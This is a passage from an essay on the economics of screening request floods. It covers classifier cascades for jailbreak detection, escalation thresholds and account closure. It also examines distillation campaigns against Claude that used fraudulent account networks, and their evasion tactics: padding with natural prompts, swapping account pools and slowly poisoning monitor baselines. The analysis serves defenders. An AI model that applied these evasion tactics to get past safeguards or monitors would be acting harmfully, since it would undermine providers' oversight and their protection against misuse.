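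A cheaper first stage makes this swing larger because it lowers the normal cost. With a probe that costs almost nothing and escalates 5.5% of traffic, the normal cost is about 0.055 units per request. If an attack makes everything escalate, the cost rises to one unit, or about 18 times as much. That is still no more than the cost of checking everything with the second stage.

The same calculation shows why human reviewers belong at the end. *Escalate or Close* (2026) studies how to screen web requests for attacks. On a service with ten million requests a day, running a fast classifier called Jev on everything would cost about $93,000 a year. If the slow stage examines 5% of harmless traffic, it costs more than Jev once each examination costs more than 20 Jev calls, or about $0.0005. Having people spend a minute on each of those requests would cost $290,000 a day at the American wage used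 earlier, 58 cents a minute. Even at an escalation rate of 0.1%, reviewers would receive 10,000 requests a day, enough to occupy about 21 of them full time.

### What a weak first stage loses

The second stage cannot catch an attack that the first stage does not forward. *Escalate or Close* measured this effect by putting a filter that was even cheaper to run in front of Jev. The filter forwarded only the most suspicious 20% of traffic. On one family of attacks that the models had not seen in training, Jev alone escalated 99%. The cascade escalated only 19% with a filter based on short character or word sequences, and 79% with a small language model. With a set of rules that scored how unusual each request looked, it escalated 97%, even though no one had trained them on attacks. But on recent real-world exploits, the cascade with these rules escalated 73%, compared with 98% for Jev alone.

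Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, found the same problem in a three-stage filter for adversarial prompts. The filter applies fixed text patterns, then a simple word-based classifier on an ordinary processor, then a small neural network on a graphics processor. On familiar kinds of prompts, the word-based classifier settled 80% of cases almost as accurately as the best classifiers. On unfamiliar kinds, it confidently labeled 72% of attacks as harmless, so they never reached the neural network. Two thresholds protect against an early stage's uncertain judgments but not its confident mistakes.

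Checking a random sample of the requests that got through will rarely expose this problem, because so few are harmful. If the first stage lets through a million requests a day and 30 are harmful, a 1% sample will contain a harmful one about every three days. The defender can find the problem faster by adding known attacks to the stream as test items, especially if they include kinds that the classifier did not see in training.

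Adding a second stage can also increase false alarms. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, tested a small security model that first gives a quick verdict and then, if unsure, generates a written answer. The quick verdict alone caught 88.9% of jailbreak requests and wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless ones. The cascade caught 94.4% but wrongly flagged 14.8%, because the slower method raised far more false alarms. If 1% of requests were attacks, the share of flagged requests that were attacks would fall from about 12% to 6%. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

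### Choosing the thresholds

Suppose a request with a given first-stage score is harmful with probability p. Letting it through has an expected loss of p × M, where M is the damage from a miss. Blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × A, where A is the damage from a false alarm. Escalating it costs k, the price of the second check. If the second check is always right, the policy with the lowest expected loss is to let the request through when p is below k/M, block it when p is above 1 − k/A, and escalate it in between.

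With a miss costing $10,000, a false alarm $5 and a second check one cent, the defender lets through only requests with less than a one-in-a-million chance of harm, blocks only those above 99.8%, and sends the rest to the second check. If the second check is a person who costs $1, the thresholds move to one in 10,000 and 80%. They should also move closer together during a flood, when each extra check displaces another item and can cost far more than usual. These thresholds require scores that match real probabilities, and the word-based classifier's scores did not on unfamiliar attacks.

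Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by weighting error rates. The false positive rate on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as the miss rate, and 25 times as much as the false positive rate on harmless requests that resemble attacks. Because the weights apply to rates and not to numbers of requests, they are less lenient toward attackers than they may look when attacks are rare. If 10 requests in a million are harmful, one missed attack raises the miss rate by ten percentage points, while it takes about 10,000 false alarms to raise the false positive rate by one point. One missed attack and 10,000 false alarms therefore carry about the same weight.

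Anthropic went much further with biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic, though it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. In August 2026, after rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, the company reported about 85% fewer biology-related blocks, while the classifier still generally caught harmful requests and those for dual-use research. A better classifier can reduce false alarms without letting more attacks through, whereas moving a threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

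When the classifier flags a biology query, Fable 5 passes it to a less capable model instead of refusing it. The user still gets an answer, so a false alarm does less harm and the company can set a lower threshold for flagging queries.

### The "crying wolf" problem

Thresholds often reflect the incentives of whoever sets them. If a team is held responsible only for the attacks its stage misses, it can protect itself by escalating almost everything, and the next stage then has to find the harmful items among many harmless ones.

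*A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) analyzes this problem in banking. Banks monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to the government, which chooses which to investigate. If the government prosecutes money laundering that a bank failed to report, it fines the bank, but it does not penalize unnecessary reports. A bank also cannot fit everything it knows about how suspicious a transaction is into a short report. When fines are too high, banks report even transactions they think are probably innocent. In the extreme case, they report everything, and the government learns nothing from the reports.

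A simplified version of the model shows where this happens. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 transactions are money laundering and the bank's monitoring classifies transactions correctly 90% of the time. It flags 108 transactions as suspicious, 9 of which are laundering, and misses one laundering case among the 892 that look clean. Suppose also that each report costs the bank $10 and that the government uncovers half of all unreported laundering. Reporting a suspicious transaction then pays off once the fine exceeds $240, and reporting a clean-looking one pays off once the fine exceeds about $17,800. Above the higher threshold, the bank reports all 1,000 transactions. The government receives one more true case and 891 more false ones, and precision falls from 8.3% to 1%.

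Takáts found that the American experience fitted the model. In the decade before the paper, fines rose, especially after the Patriot Act of 2001, and banks filed more reports. But money-laundering prosecutions fell, while estimates of the amount laundered stayed about the same. Other changes in enforcement could also explain this pattern. By contrast, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared Italian banks' reporting before and after inspections and found that inspections led to more reports, and not only more low-quality ones. Pressure on a screener can therefore produce better screening as well as defensive reporting, perhaps depending on how strong the pressure is and whether anyone checks the reports' quality.

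Takáts proposes lower fines and a fee for each report, since every report dilutes the value of the others. A cascade can similarly penalize the first stage for each escalation or give it an escalation budget. *Escalate or Close* uses such a budget, setting the threshold so that about 5% of harmless traffic reaches the slow stage. This prevents over-reporting on normal days but does not limit the load during an attack, because the budget is based on ordinary harmless traffic and decoys are built to score higher.

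## Judging senders and batches instead of single items

A cascade judges each item on its own, but an attacker who floods a screener has to send many items, and each one adds a little evidence. Suppose a filter flags 0.1% of ordinary items and 0.5% of the items in an attacker's campaign. If campaigns are rare, most flags still come from ordinary senders, so a single flag is weak evidence. But a batch of 10,000 ordinary items should produce about 10 flags, while a batch of 10,000 campaign items should produce about 50. An ordinary batch would reach 50 flags by chance alone less than once in a billion billion times.

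If the defender investigates every batch with at least 30 flags, fewer than one such campaign in 1,000 escapes, and only about one ordinary batch in four million is investigated needlessly. Smaller batches give much weaker evidence. With 1,000 items per sender, the expected number of flags is 1 for an ordinary sender and 5 for an attacker, and a threshold of five flags catches 56% of campaigns and one ordinary sender in 270. If one sender in 1,000 is an attacker, only about 13% of the senders who reach the threshold are attackers, so the base-rate problem affects senders as well as single items.

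Volume helps the defender because the expected gap grows in proportion to the number of items, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that number. With 100 times as many items, the gap is 100 times larger but the variation is only 10 times larger. The attacker can respond by sending fewer items, making them look more ordinary, or spreading them over accounts that the defender does not think to combine.

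The calculation also ignores differences among ordinary senders. A legitimate security company that asks an AI model about hacking all day may have a flag rate of 0.5%. A high count is therefore a reason to investigate a sender, and comparing that sender with similar customers is more informative than comparing it with everyone.

### Duplicates, groups and limits

The cheapest way to judge items together is to remove duplicates. A program computes a short fingerprint of each item, and items with the same fingerprint share one verdict. But changing a single character changes an exact fingerprint, and a language model can reword each decoy for a fraction of a cent. A defender can instead group items that are similar in meaning or structure and have reviewers open a few from each group. The log-screening cascade described earlier also merged related signals, as software maintainers do with duplicate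 bug reports.

Clearing a whole group based on a sample is risky because an attacker can hide one harmful item among 199 harmless ones that resemble it. Reviewers who open five of the 200 have a 2.5% chance of seeing it. Using a verdict on a group only to block or delay items, and clearing only exact copies of an item that someone has checked, is safer. Grouping can also make a rare item easier to see. In subscription bombing, most sign-up confirmations resemble each other, so a bank's warning should fall outside the main group.

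A limit per sender caps how many items one account can submit in a given time. With a cap of 20 a day, sending the earlier flood of 9,999 decoys in one day takes 500 accounts. The flood cost $100 at one cent per item. It costs $600 if each account costs $1, and about $5,100 if each costs $10. The cap does nothing against subscription bombing, in which many genuine companies send a few emails each.

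### Closing accounts after repeated flags

Closing accounts weakens an attacker who keeps trying. Suppose each attempt to get a harmful answer has a 0.1% chance of success, the filter flags 90% of failed attempts, and the third flag closes the account. A sender gets about 3.3 attempts on average (3 divided by 0.9), so the chance of success per account is roughly 0.3%.

An attacker with one permanent account can make 1,000 attempts at one cent each, spending $10 for a 63% chance of at least one success. If the defender closes accounts, the attacker needs about 300 of them for the same chance. At $5 per account, the total is about $1,500, nearly all of it for accounts.

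The defender also has to decide how long a flag counts. If flags never expire, a person who sends 10 harmless requests a day has about a 70% chance of losing the account within a year, even though the filter wrongly flags only 0.1% of requests. If only flags from the same day count together, about one such person in 23,000 loses the account each year. But an attacker who knows this rule can make two attempts a day from each account and never lose one. With a hundred accounts, the attacker can make 1,000 attempts in five days. If the rule instead uses the share of an account's items that are flagged, the attacker can lower that share by adding harmless items.

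### Many false identities

Security researchers use the term "Sybil accounts" for false identities that one person or group controls. Once account closures make replacement accounts the attacker's main expense, the defense depends on how much money and time each new account takes, including the email address, payment card, any identity check and setup. Defenders can add fees or computational puzzles, though attackers can reduce their expenses by stealing what they need to open accounts.

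Recent distillation campaigns against AI companies show the scale attackers can reach. Distillation, which means training a weaker AI model on the answers of a stronger one, is common and legitimate, but Anthropic forbids competitors to distill its Claude models without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

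The companies reached Claude through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace any account that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated requests from other customers. This mixing dilutes an account's record by lowering the share of its traffic that looks suspicious.

Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning completely. Nobody would block this prompt on its own, but it became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic also used evidence from outside the text of the prompts, such as DeepSeek's accounts sharing payment methods and sending identical traffic patterns at coordinated times.

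The campaigns grew after February. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign that spring. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, adds cases involving Moonshot and Xiaomi. Anthropic does not give the price of an account, so the last column of this table assumes $10.

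| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account | Account cost per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 | 1.5 cents |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | 28.8 million | 25,000 | 1,150 | 0.9 cents |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 1,500 | 270 | 4 cents |
| Moonshot, ten days | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 | 18 cents |

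At the same price, an account that survives only 3.3 attempts costs the attacker $3 per attempt. Closing accounts is much less effective against distillation. Each request looks harmless, so an account can last for hundreds of exchanges, and each one gives the attacker a useful answer.

Banning accounts also did not stop these senders for long. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The resellers open accounts with false identities and stolen credit cards, and they also use access keys stolen from real customers. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to the organization behind them and act against all of its accounts together. It can also require suspicious users to verify their identity, which raises the price of a replacement account.

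### Finding accounts that act together

When attackers hide the payment and network details that link their accounts, the defender can still examine their requests. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested this approach by adding simulated campaigns to real chat logs. Each campaign used 50 accounts, each sending no more than a typical user. Monitors that looked at one account at a time caught almost nothing. A monitor that looked for groups of accounts with jointly unusual topics caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%.

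Khilar then filled half of each campaign with natural prompts. This padding makes each account's departure from ordinary topics smaller, but the accounts still depart in the same direction. A version of the monitor that compares only directions caught the padded campaigns in 50% to 96% of weeks, while two other versions caught none. Some better-disguised campaigns evaded every version, but a small model trained on their answers gained at most 42% as much skill as one trained on an undisguised campaign. The 42% figure comes from one small model and one math test.

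The main weakness is scale. The 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of those under observation, whereas a real provider might have 100,000 accounts. When attackers held 2.5% of accounts or fewer, Khilar found no version that detected them reliably without frequent false alarms. Group monitoring looks more promising for finding the rest of a campaign after other evidence has exposed part of it. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, the method identified 96% to 100% of the campaign's total, though this test assumed that the defender knew the campaign's size.

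Attackers can save money by reusing accounts, but reuse leaves a record. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) uses that record to score accounts that review products. Its method measures how far a product's ratings in a given period depart from their usual pattern, without looking at who wrote them. It subtracts the departure expected from chance, so the result can be negative. Each account's score is the sum of these results over all the reviews it wrote. Accounts that keep appearing where ratings are distorted mostly gain points, while honest but active reviewers both gain and lose them.

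Guo and colleagues inserted the same fake ratings into historical Amazon data several times, using fewer accounts each time. When accounts were reused least, the score ranked a fake account above an honest one half the time, no better than chance. When accounts were reused most, it did so about 80% of the time. The method does not cover attackers with free, disposable accounts, so it too works best where accounts are expensive.

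### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to judge some senders by their record. The Act lets anyone notify a platform of illegal content, so someone could flood it with notices. Under Article 23, a platform must stop processing notices from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones, but only for a reasonable period and after warning them. The same article requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content.

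Platforms have to decide case by case, considering the number of bad notices, their share of everything the person submitted, the gravity of the misuse and, where possible, the person's intention. Using both the number and the share avoids the weakness of relying on either alone. In the Council of the European Union's text of the act, a notice is manifestly unfounded if a layperson can see that it is unfounded "without any substantive analysis", so the rule covers notices that are quick to reject. A plausible AI-written notice that takes a lawyer half an hour to refute would probably not count, although it takes up far more of reviewers' time.

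Article 22 gives priority to notices from trusted flaggers, organizations that a national regulator has approved for their expertise, accuracy and independence from platforms. Platforms still check whether the content is illegal. If a trusted flagger submits many inaccurate notices, the platform must inform the regulator, which can suspend the flagger's status during an investigation and then revoke it. Trusted flaggers therefore risk losing their priority, a risk that new accounts don't face.

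The act's preamble calls for a limited number of trusted flaggers, since priority is less useful when many senders have it. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines* (2026) reported over 70 trusted flaggers in May 2026, including the Bank of Ireland for financial scams.

### Costs for honest senders

Judging people by their group will catch some who did nothing wrong. In one of Khilar's tests, ten accounts running the same public math test on a model set off the most robust monitor every week, and three accounts did so in 34% of weeks. A company comparing AI models would look much the same to the monitor. Closing an account can also punish the wrong person if an attacker has stolen a customer's access key. A single account can also serve many people, as Anthropic found with one that belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

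People who lose an account need a way to appeal, and reviewers need evidence to judge the appeal. Appeals Centre Europe settles disputes between users and platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) found that in the vast majority of suspension cases, platforms fail to supply the content needed for an independent review. According to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, such bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of resolved disputes. People mostly contest decisions they believe are wrong, so this figure is not an error rate for all platform decisions.

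Some defenses are nearly impossible to appeal. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, an advisory from three US security agencies recommends subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. A wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without learning why. The advisory also recommends sharing signals between companies, which makes it harder for a banned attacker to move to another company but can spread one company's mistake to others.

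Legitimate newcomers have no record, so an attacker with a new account looks just like them. Low limits on new accounts restrict both groups, and attackers may find it easier to wait than legitimate users do. Easy entry also helps attackers. Anthropic found that fraudsters most often exploited the routes meant for students, security researchers and startups, and it tightened the checks there.

Adding up evidence also requires the defender to keep it, which conflicts with privacy. One research platform that evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions used a service that retains no data, which hid what its users asked. Keeping counts of flags instead of full conversations is less intrusive, but it gives investigators less evidence for telling an attacker from an unusual customer.

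A patient attacker can stay below any threshold, though at the cost of speed. Khilar estimates how much such an attacker can collect. If a share p of ordinary requests would be useful to the attacker, then among n requests the attacker can hide roughly this many extra useful ones from a monitor with a false alarm rate of α:

√(2p(1 − p) × n × ln(1/α))

If p is 1.48%, α is 1% and there are 1,640 requests a week for twelve weeks, ordinary users would send about 291 useful requests, and the attacker can add about 51. Quadrupling the traffic only doubles the number the attacker can add.

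The formula assumes the monitor has a reliable picture of ordinary traffic, and a slow campaign can corrupt that picture. When Khilar increased a campaign gradually during the weeks the monitor used to learn what was normal, the most robust version detected it in only 32% of weeks, down from 98%. Khilar advises providers to keep frozen copies of older reference data and check whether their thresholds are drifting.

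## Charging senders or requiring proof

An attacker who stays below every threshold still has to send items, and the defender can require something from the sender for each one. This may be money, computing time, a deposit, one of a limited number of slots, reputation or proof. The requirement works if it burdens bad senders more than good ones, relative to what an item is worth to each.

*Resource Burning for Permissionless Systems* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2020) illustrates this with a game about college. A job is worth 2 units to any student. Students learn nothing at college, but finishing it costs a smart student 1 unit and a weak student 3. Only smart students attend, so employers can safely hire graduates. If college cost everyone 1 unit, all students would attend and employers couldn't use a degree to identify the smart ones.

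As with spam, attackers who rely on volume are at a disadvantage. At $1 per item, the earlier flood of 9,999 decoys costs about $10,000, while an honest sender with one item pays $1. The disadvantage shrinks if each item is worth a lot to the attacker, and it disappears if the attacker can use other people's money or computers.

### Computational puzzles

In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), the cryptographers Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that a sender's computer should have to solve a puzzle for each message. One of them had come back from a short vacation to 241 emails. The puzzle must be moderately hard to solve but easy to check, for example 10 seconds of work for the sender's computer and a hundredth of a second for the recipient's. Solving many puzzles together must not save any work. Each solution depends on the message, the recipient and the time, so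 a spammer cannot reuse it. Recipients could exempt frequent correspondents.

Adam Back independently proposed a simpler version in 1997, and *Hashcash* (Back, 2002) describes it in full. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of bits that looks random. The sender hashes the recipient's address together with one number after another until the result begins with, say, 20 zeros. Each try has a one in 2²⁰ chance of success, so the sender needs about a million tries on average, but the recipient can check the answer with one calculation. Each additional zero doubles the sender's average work.

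Proof of work shows only that a computer did a calculation, so a recipient who accepts the solution still has to check whether the message is harmful. Requiring it can only reduce how many messages arrive.

### How hard the puzzle would have to be

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated whether any level of difficulty would stop spammers without also stopping honest senders. Their argument has five premises:

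1. The puzzle should reduce spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate email. The best filters of the time achieved 6%, so a smaller improvement would not justify rebuilding the email system.
2. An average computer sends 60 legitimate emails a day. This comes from 25 billion legitimate emails and 260 million computers, leaving out the roughly 40% of emails that go through mailing lists.
3. A spammer who buys computers needs about $2 a day from each, half for running costs and half for wages. Spammers had once charged as much as 0.1 cents per email and could do so again, which would make 2,000 emails a day profitable. Holding each computer to that number takes a puzzle of 43 seconds.
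4. A spammer who hijacks computers pays for neither the machines nor the electricity. If spammers control a million of them, each may send only 250 emails a day, which takes a puzzle of 346 seconds.
5. Honest senders differ widely in how much they send.

The limit of 2,000 emails is 33 times what an average computer sends. But spammers would buy fast computers, and even the fairest puzzles run four times faster on some machines than on others, which reduces the margin to about 8 times. For hijacked computers, it is about 4 times. Laurie and Clayton had hoped for a margin of many orders of magnitude.

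They then checked the sending records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The two limits would have left 0.6% and 1.6% of customers unable to send all their email on the day studied. However, many people turn on their computers only shortly before they send email, so they cannot solve puzzles around the clock as a spammer can. Measured by the hour, the limits would have affected 5% and 13% of customers.

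The number of hijacked computers is the least certain figure. If it were 100,000 instead of a million, the margin would be about 40, and few honest senders would notice the limit. The calculation for spammers who buy their computers would still give a margin of only 8.

Puzzles look even weaker against today's personalized phishing. An AI-written phishing email earns perhaps 32 cents on average, by the lower of the two earlier estimates. At Laurie and Clayton's running cost of $1 a day per computer, 32 cents pays for nearly eight hours of computing. A puzzle would have to take at least that long to make the email unprofitable, and no honest sender would wait that long.

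### Charging according to reputation

Back (2004), in *Re*, an email to Clayton, objected that the calculation assumed a charge for every email, and pointed to a scheme that charges only for first messages between strangers. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, answered that they had wanted to test pure proof of work. He wrote that schemes like Back's might change the result but add many complications.

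Liu and Camp (2006), in *When Proof of Work Works*, accepted Laurie and Clayton's figures but rejected requiring the same amount of work from every sender. In their scheme, a new sender solves a 350-second puzzle for each of the first 14 emails. If a spam filter flags none of them, later puzzles take 10 seconds. After any flagged email, the sender must solve 350-second puzzles for the next 14. In a simulation with a filter that catches 99% of spam and wrongly flags 1% of honest email, spammers spent an average of 349 seconds per email and honest senders spent 52.

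The scheme can work with a weaker filter. If the filter catches only 30% of spam, the chance that 14 spam emails in a row escape is below 1%, so spammers almost always have to do the larger amount of work. But the scheme fails if the filter catches almost nothing. In the university phishing experiment described earlier, a commercial filter flagged one of 3,949 AI-written emails. At that rate, an attacker who got past the first 14 emails would spend about 11 seconds on each later one, much less than honest senders spent in Liu and Camp's simulation.

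Honest newcomers also need about 82 minutes of computing to send their first 14 emails. Liu and Camp justify this with a security company's finding that more than 95% of email from previously unseen internet addresses was malicious. A service where most newcomers are honest would have less reason to require this work.

Proof of work never became common in email. Liu suggests in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work* that one reason may be that models of it assume everyone uses it. A recipient who requires senders to solve puzzles loses a lot of honest mail when most senders don't have the software to solve them.

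### Anubis and the AI crawlers

Puzzles returned in 2025 as a defense against crawlers, programs that download web pages in bulk, often to collect training data for AI. Many websites installed Anubis, a free program that makes a visitor's browser solve a Hashcash-style puzzle before the page loads. By default, the puzzle takes about 65,000 tries, and solving it gives the visitor access for a week.

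Tavis Ormandy argues in *Anubis* that solving the puzzles costs crawlers practically nothing. He measured a small virtual machine, of a kind Google offers for free, at about two million tries a second. He used the project's 11,508 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub as a stand-in for the number of websites using it. The machine could solve a week's puzzles for all of them in about six minutes. Meanwhile, people with old or limited devices fill the project's forums with complaints.

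Defenders of Anubis object that many crawlers do not store the week-long pass, so they have to solve the puzzle repeatedly. This raises the cost only slightly. At Ormandy's speed, one puzzle takes about a thirtieth of a second, so solving one for each of a million pages would take about nine hours on the small machine. At one cent an hour, that would cost about 9 cents.

Websites can make the puzzle harder. A puzzle two levels above the default takes 256 times as much work and costs about $22 per million pages. According to monsieuricon, who posts on the Linux kernel project's social network, only extremely patient people can use a site at that level. Others in the discussion suspected that crawlers operating through people's home devices pass the puzzles on to faster central servers.

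Even so, Anubis helped some websites. Brucker (2025), in *More attacks by dump AI-bots*, reported in November that it was greatly reducing the load on attacked servers, though he expected crawlers to learn to solve the puzzles once enough sites used them. Some could already solve them by August, according to Andy (2025), in *Re*, a message to a Debian Linux mailing list. The most likely explanation for the early success is that many crawlers could not run the puzzle code. In that case, the real obstacle was adding a solver, which a crawler's operator has to do only once for all websites.

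A commenter on flexagoon's *You Don't Need Anubis* explained why puzzles work better against password guessers and spammers than against crawlers. Someone guessing passwords makes millions of wrong guesses for each right one, so a little computation per guess adds up to a lot per success. Spammers also need many tries for each success, but a crawler gets a useful page almost every time it solves a puzzle.

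### A price that rises during an attack

If a puzzle's difficulty is fixed, it has to be high enough for the worst attack, and honest senders have to do the same work even when there is no attack. Back suggested making the puzzle harder when a server is busy. *TOGCOM* (Gupta, Saia and Young, 2020) develops this idea for computer networks that anyone can join, where an attacker may try to join under many false identities.

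Suppose J honest participants join per second, R participants join per second in total, and each pays an entry price c. In a large attack nearly all arrivals belong to the attacker, who therefore spends about

T = c × R

Honest newcomers spend c × J. Existing members also have a cost. Whenever arrivals and departures add up to one eleventh of the membership, every member has to solve an easy puzzle, and the network removes those who do not. Faster arrivals trigger more of these checks, which cost honest members about R per second. A high entry price burdens newcomers, while a low one lets in more false identities and triggers more checks. The two costs balance when c × J = R, so the best price is

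c = R / J

Substituting this price into the first equation gives T = R² / J, so R = √(TJ). Honest newcomers spend c × J, which equals R. The checks cost the same amount, for a total of about 2√(TJ).

If one honest newcomer joins the network each second, an attacker who spends 10,000 units a second can add about 100 identities a second, at 100 units each. Honest newcomers together spend 100 units a second. If the attacker spends 100 times as much, the number of identities added per second, the price of each and the honest newcomers' spending all rise only tenfold. If a screening pipeline charged for items in the same way, the number of items an attacker could submit would grow only with the square root of the attacker's budget.

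The network can set this price without knowing who is honest. It charges each newcomer an amount equal to the number of recent arrivals, counted over the usual time between honest arrivals. If one honest participant usually arrives each second, the price is the number of arrivals in the last second.

Each honest newcomer still pays the same price as the attacker, so an attacker can keep honest people out by raising it. The price equals √(T/J), where T is the attacker's spending per second and J is the number of honest arrivals per second. With one honest arrival per second, an attacker who spends 2,500 units a second raises the price to 50 units. Honest people then stay away if joining is worth less than 50 units to them, which might be enough for an attacker who wants to shut down a reporting channel.

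The model also makes the strong assumptions that the attacker holds at most one eighteenth of the computing power, that nobody can steal solutions or prepare them in advance, and that honest arrivals don't bunch together or suddenly change rate. A rush before a deadline or after a news story would break the last assumption, and every sender would have to do more computation even though nobody was attacking.

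In simulations based on four real networks, including Bitcoin, honest participants spent up to 100 times less with the method than with earlier defenses. The advantage may be smaller for screening. For fake online reviews, where people would spend effort solving tests of human perception, Gupta and colleagues conjecture that honest spending grows roughly with T to the power of 2/3, where T is the attacker's spending. If the attacker spends a million units, honest spending would be about 10,000 units, compared with 1,000 under square-root growth, ignoring constant factors.

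### Refundable deposits

A deposit can charge good and bad senders differently even though both put down the same amount. Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, propose an "attention bond". The recipient announces a price, which a stranger must deposit with a first message. After reading the message, the recipient either keeps the deposit or returns it.

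The expected cost to the sender is the deposit times the chance of losing it. Suppose the deposit is 50 cents, and recipients keep it for 2% of honest messages and 90% of unwanted ones. Honest senders then pay an average of 1 cent per message, and spammers pay 45 cents. Those 45 cents are more than the lower estimate of what an AI-written phishing email earns (32 cents) but less than the higher one ($1.72).

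Deposits charge bad senders more than good ones only if recipients return them fairly, and recipients profit from keeping them. In Loder and colleagues' model, recipients tend to set the deposit higher than is best for everyone together. They may also take more from a sender who gains a lot from the contact, even if the message was welcome. Worse senders are sure to pay more only if the gap in how much recipients value the messages is larger than the gap in how much the senders can gain. A defender could reduce the temptation by giving forfeited deposits to a third party, but then the recipient wouldn't be compensated for wasted time.

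Deposits also depend on accurate review, since an attacker gets the money back when a reviewer mistakes a decoy for an honest item. A 50-cent deposit may compensate someone for reading an advertisement but not for losing a bank account.

Hijacked computers are a problem here too. Lim (2008), in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam*, warns that they may make the scheme infeasible, presumably because attackers could make their victims pay the deposits. The blog *Internet and e-mail policy and practice* objected that the payment system would cost billions of dollars to build and become a constant source of fraud. Deposits are more practical on a platform that already handles its users' payments.

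### Fees, caps and reputation

A fee is simpler than a deposit because nobody has to decide whether to return it. Loder and colleagues cite an experiment in which email postage made senders more selective and reduced the number of messages. Charging per message reduced the number more than a flat charge for access did. But honest senders pay a fee every time, and it is especially hard to justify when they are doing the recipient a favor. The maintainers of curl, for example, decided against charging people who report vulnerabilities.

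A cap on items per sender also discourages weak items, because each one uses a slot that could have gone to a better one. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is limiting each author to five submissions for its 2027 edition. According to the program committee's *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work.

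The conference's public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 papers in November 2026, up from about 800. Nobody knows how many there would have been without the new rules, so the increase does not prove that the rules failed. But a cap of five papers per author can do little to limit the total. If every paper had one author, 333 people could submit 1,665 papers without exceeding the cap. It mainly prevents a few people from taking up a large share of the reviewers' time.

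The video comes closer to requiring more work from bad authors than from good ones. Authors who understand their paper can explain it with little preparation, while others must first learn it or read out a script. But AI can write the script, and reviewers have to spend some time watching the video.

Publishing the names puts the authors' reputations at stake. A bad paper can embarrass a well-known researcher, but it does little harm to an unknown one and none to someone using a false identity. Reputation alone therefore deters the people who are least likely to flood a conference. Where new identities are easy to create, newcomers need to face some other burden until they have a reputation to lose, as in Liu and Camp's scheme.

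### Proof as the price of entry

Dwork and Naor regretted that solving their puzzles had no use beyond deterrence, and hoped someone would find a scheme in which the work was useful. Requiring evidence for a claim makes the work useful when the evidence is easy to check. Someone reporting a software bug can include a failing test, a short program that shows the software doing something wrong. Someone reporting a vulnerability can include a working demonstration of the attack.

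Such proof moves most of the work of checking to the sender. A computer can run the test in seconds, whereas a reviewer without one may spend hours trying to reproduce the problem. The requirement also adds little work for a person who has found a real flaw, since they have usually done most of what is needed to demonstrate it. A person who has invented a flaw cannot produce an honest demonstration, however much effort they put in.

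Suppose a project receives 1,000 vulnerability reports a day, of which 10 are real, and each takes half an hour to review. Reviewing them all would take 500 hours. Suppose the project instead reviews only reports whose test passes an automatic check. If eight of the real reports and 2% of the false ones pass, reviewers have about 28 reports to read, which takes 14 hours. The share of real reports among those they read rises from 1% to 29%, but the project misses two real vulnerabilities.

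The 2% stands for proof that is forged or irrelevant. A sender can fake a screenshot or a log, or demonstrate an attack on a copy of the software that the sender has altered. The defender should run the test on a clean copy instead of trusting the sender's record of the result. The test may itself be malicious, so it should run on an isolated machine, with a time limit to keep attackers from exhausting the checker with slow tests.

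Irrelevant proof is harder to detect automatically. A test may cause a real crash by calling a function in a way that no actual program does, or show a real fault that no attacker could exploit. A person still has to judge whether the fault matters. That is a narrower question than whether it exists, but enough trivial faults can still overwhelm reviewers.

A puzzle of fixed difficulty deters less as computing gets cheaper, but a test that exposes a serious flaw remains just as useful to the defender when AI makes tests easier to write. However, AI also makes it easier to search for tests that pass the automatic check without showing anything important, so the defender has to keep improving the check.

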